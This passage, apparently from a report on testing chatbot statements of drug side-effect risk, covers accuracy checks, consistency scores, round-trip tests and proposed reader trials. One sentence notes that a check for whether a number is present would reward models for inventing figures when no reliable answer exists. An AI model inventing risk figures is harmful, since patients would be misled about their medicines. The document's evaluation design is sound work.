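| A number is present | "25 in 1,000" | "common" |
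| The number agrees with the source | "25 in 1,000" or "2.5%" | "25%" |
| The denominators match | "25 in 1,000 and 10 in 1,000" | "1 in 40 and 1 in 100" |
| The arithmetic is right | "15 extra cases in 1,000" | "25 extra cases in 1,000" |
| Anxious wording leaves the figures unchanged | 25 in 1,000 both times | 25 in 1,000, then "rare" |

The criteria in *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* suggest also checking that the answer names the group of patients and uses the same time period for every option.

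Some test questions should have no reliable answer, and a model should pass these only if its response states that there isn't one and gives no figure. Otherwise the first check would reward models for inventing numbers.

The developer can test whether answers are stable by changing one feature of a question at a time. UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a study that presented 60 medical cases under 16 conditions each, producing 960 answers. A test of risk statements could likewise vary the patient's tone, the severity of the side effect and whether she uses the drug's brand name. The constipation figure should be the same each time.

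The developer should also send each version several times and calculate the consistency score that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used, which is the percentage of answer pairs that match. If nine of ten answers give 25 in 1,000 and one gives 25%, 36 of the 45 pairs match, and the score is 80%. A model that wrongly gave 25% every time would score 100%, so the score is useful only together with the check against the source.

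A developer could also adapt the round-trip test by Petridis and colleagues by giving a second model only the finished answer and asking how many of 1,000 users will get constipation. If the second model can't give the correct figure of 25, the answer is probably unclear. But a patient may still misread a statement that a model reads correctly, so the developer also needs to test the statement with people.

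### A randomised test with readers

Such tests are unusual. In *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 studies of language models in health communication and found only five randomised trials.

A trial of the constipation answer could randomly assign each reader to the original draft, the single figure "25 in 1,000", the full statement or the short one. Every reader would then say how many of 1,000 users get constipation and how many of those cases the drug causes. The correct answers are 25 and 15. The researchers should report how many readers come close, for example within 5 of the correct number, as well as the average guess. Readers of the draft can't know either answer, but their guesses would show how far the word misleads them.

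The trial should also test decisions, but counting how many people accept the drug isn't enough. The researchers could tell half of the readers about a drug that causes 15 extra cases and the other half about one that causes 150, with the same benefit. If a version works, clearly fewer people should accept the second drug. If both groups are equally willing to accept, the version has reassured or frightened them without informing them about the size of the risk.

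About half of the sample should be people with low numeracy, so that the researchers can report this group's results separately. In the trials by Holst and colleagues, 52% of participants got at least one of three numeracy questions wrong, and there was no credible sign that the wording affected them differently from the rest. But they all belonged to online research panels, so a new trial should also recruit in clinics, include older patients who take several medicines, and offer to read the answers aloud.

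The researchers would need about 170 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40% to 55%. Testing four versions at two levels of numeracy would take about 1,360 people. Detecting a 15-point difference in benefit between people with low and high numeracy would take about twice as many.

A second trial could let patients question the chatbot themselves, because people may leave out their age or dose, or stop reading before they reach the figures. The researchers would save each conversation and compare what the chatbot wrote with what the patient believed afterwards. They could then tell whether a patient's wrong estimate came from a wrong figure, a missing figure or a correct figure that the patient misread.
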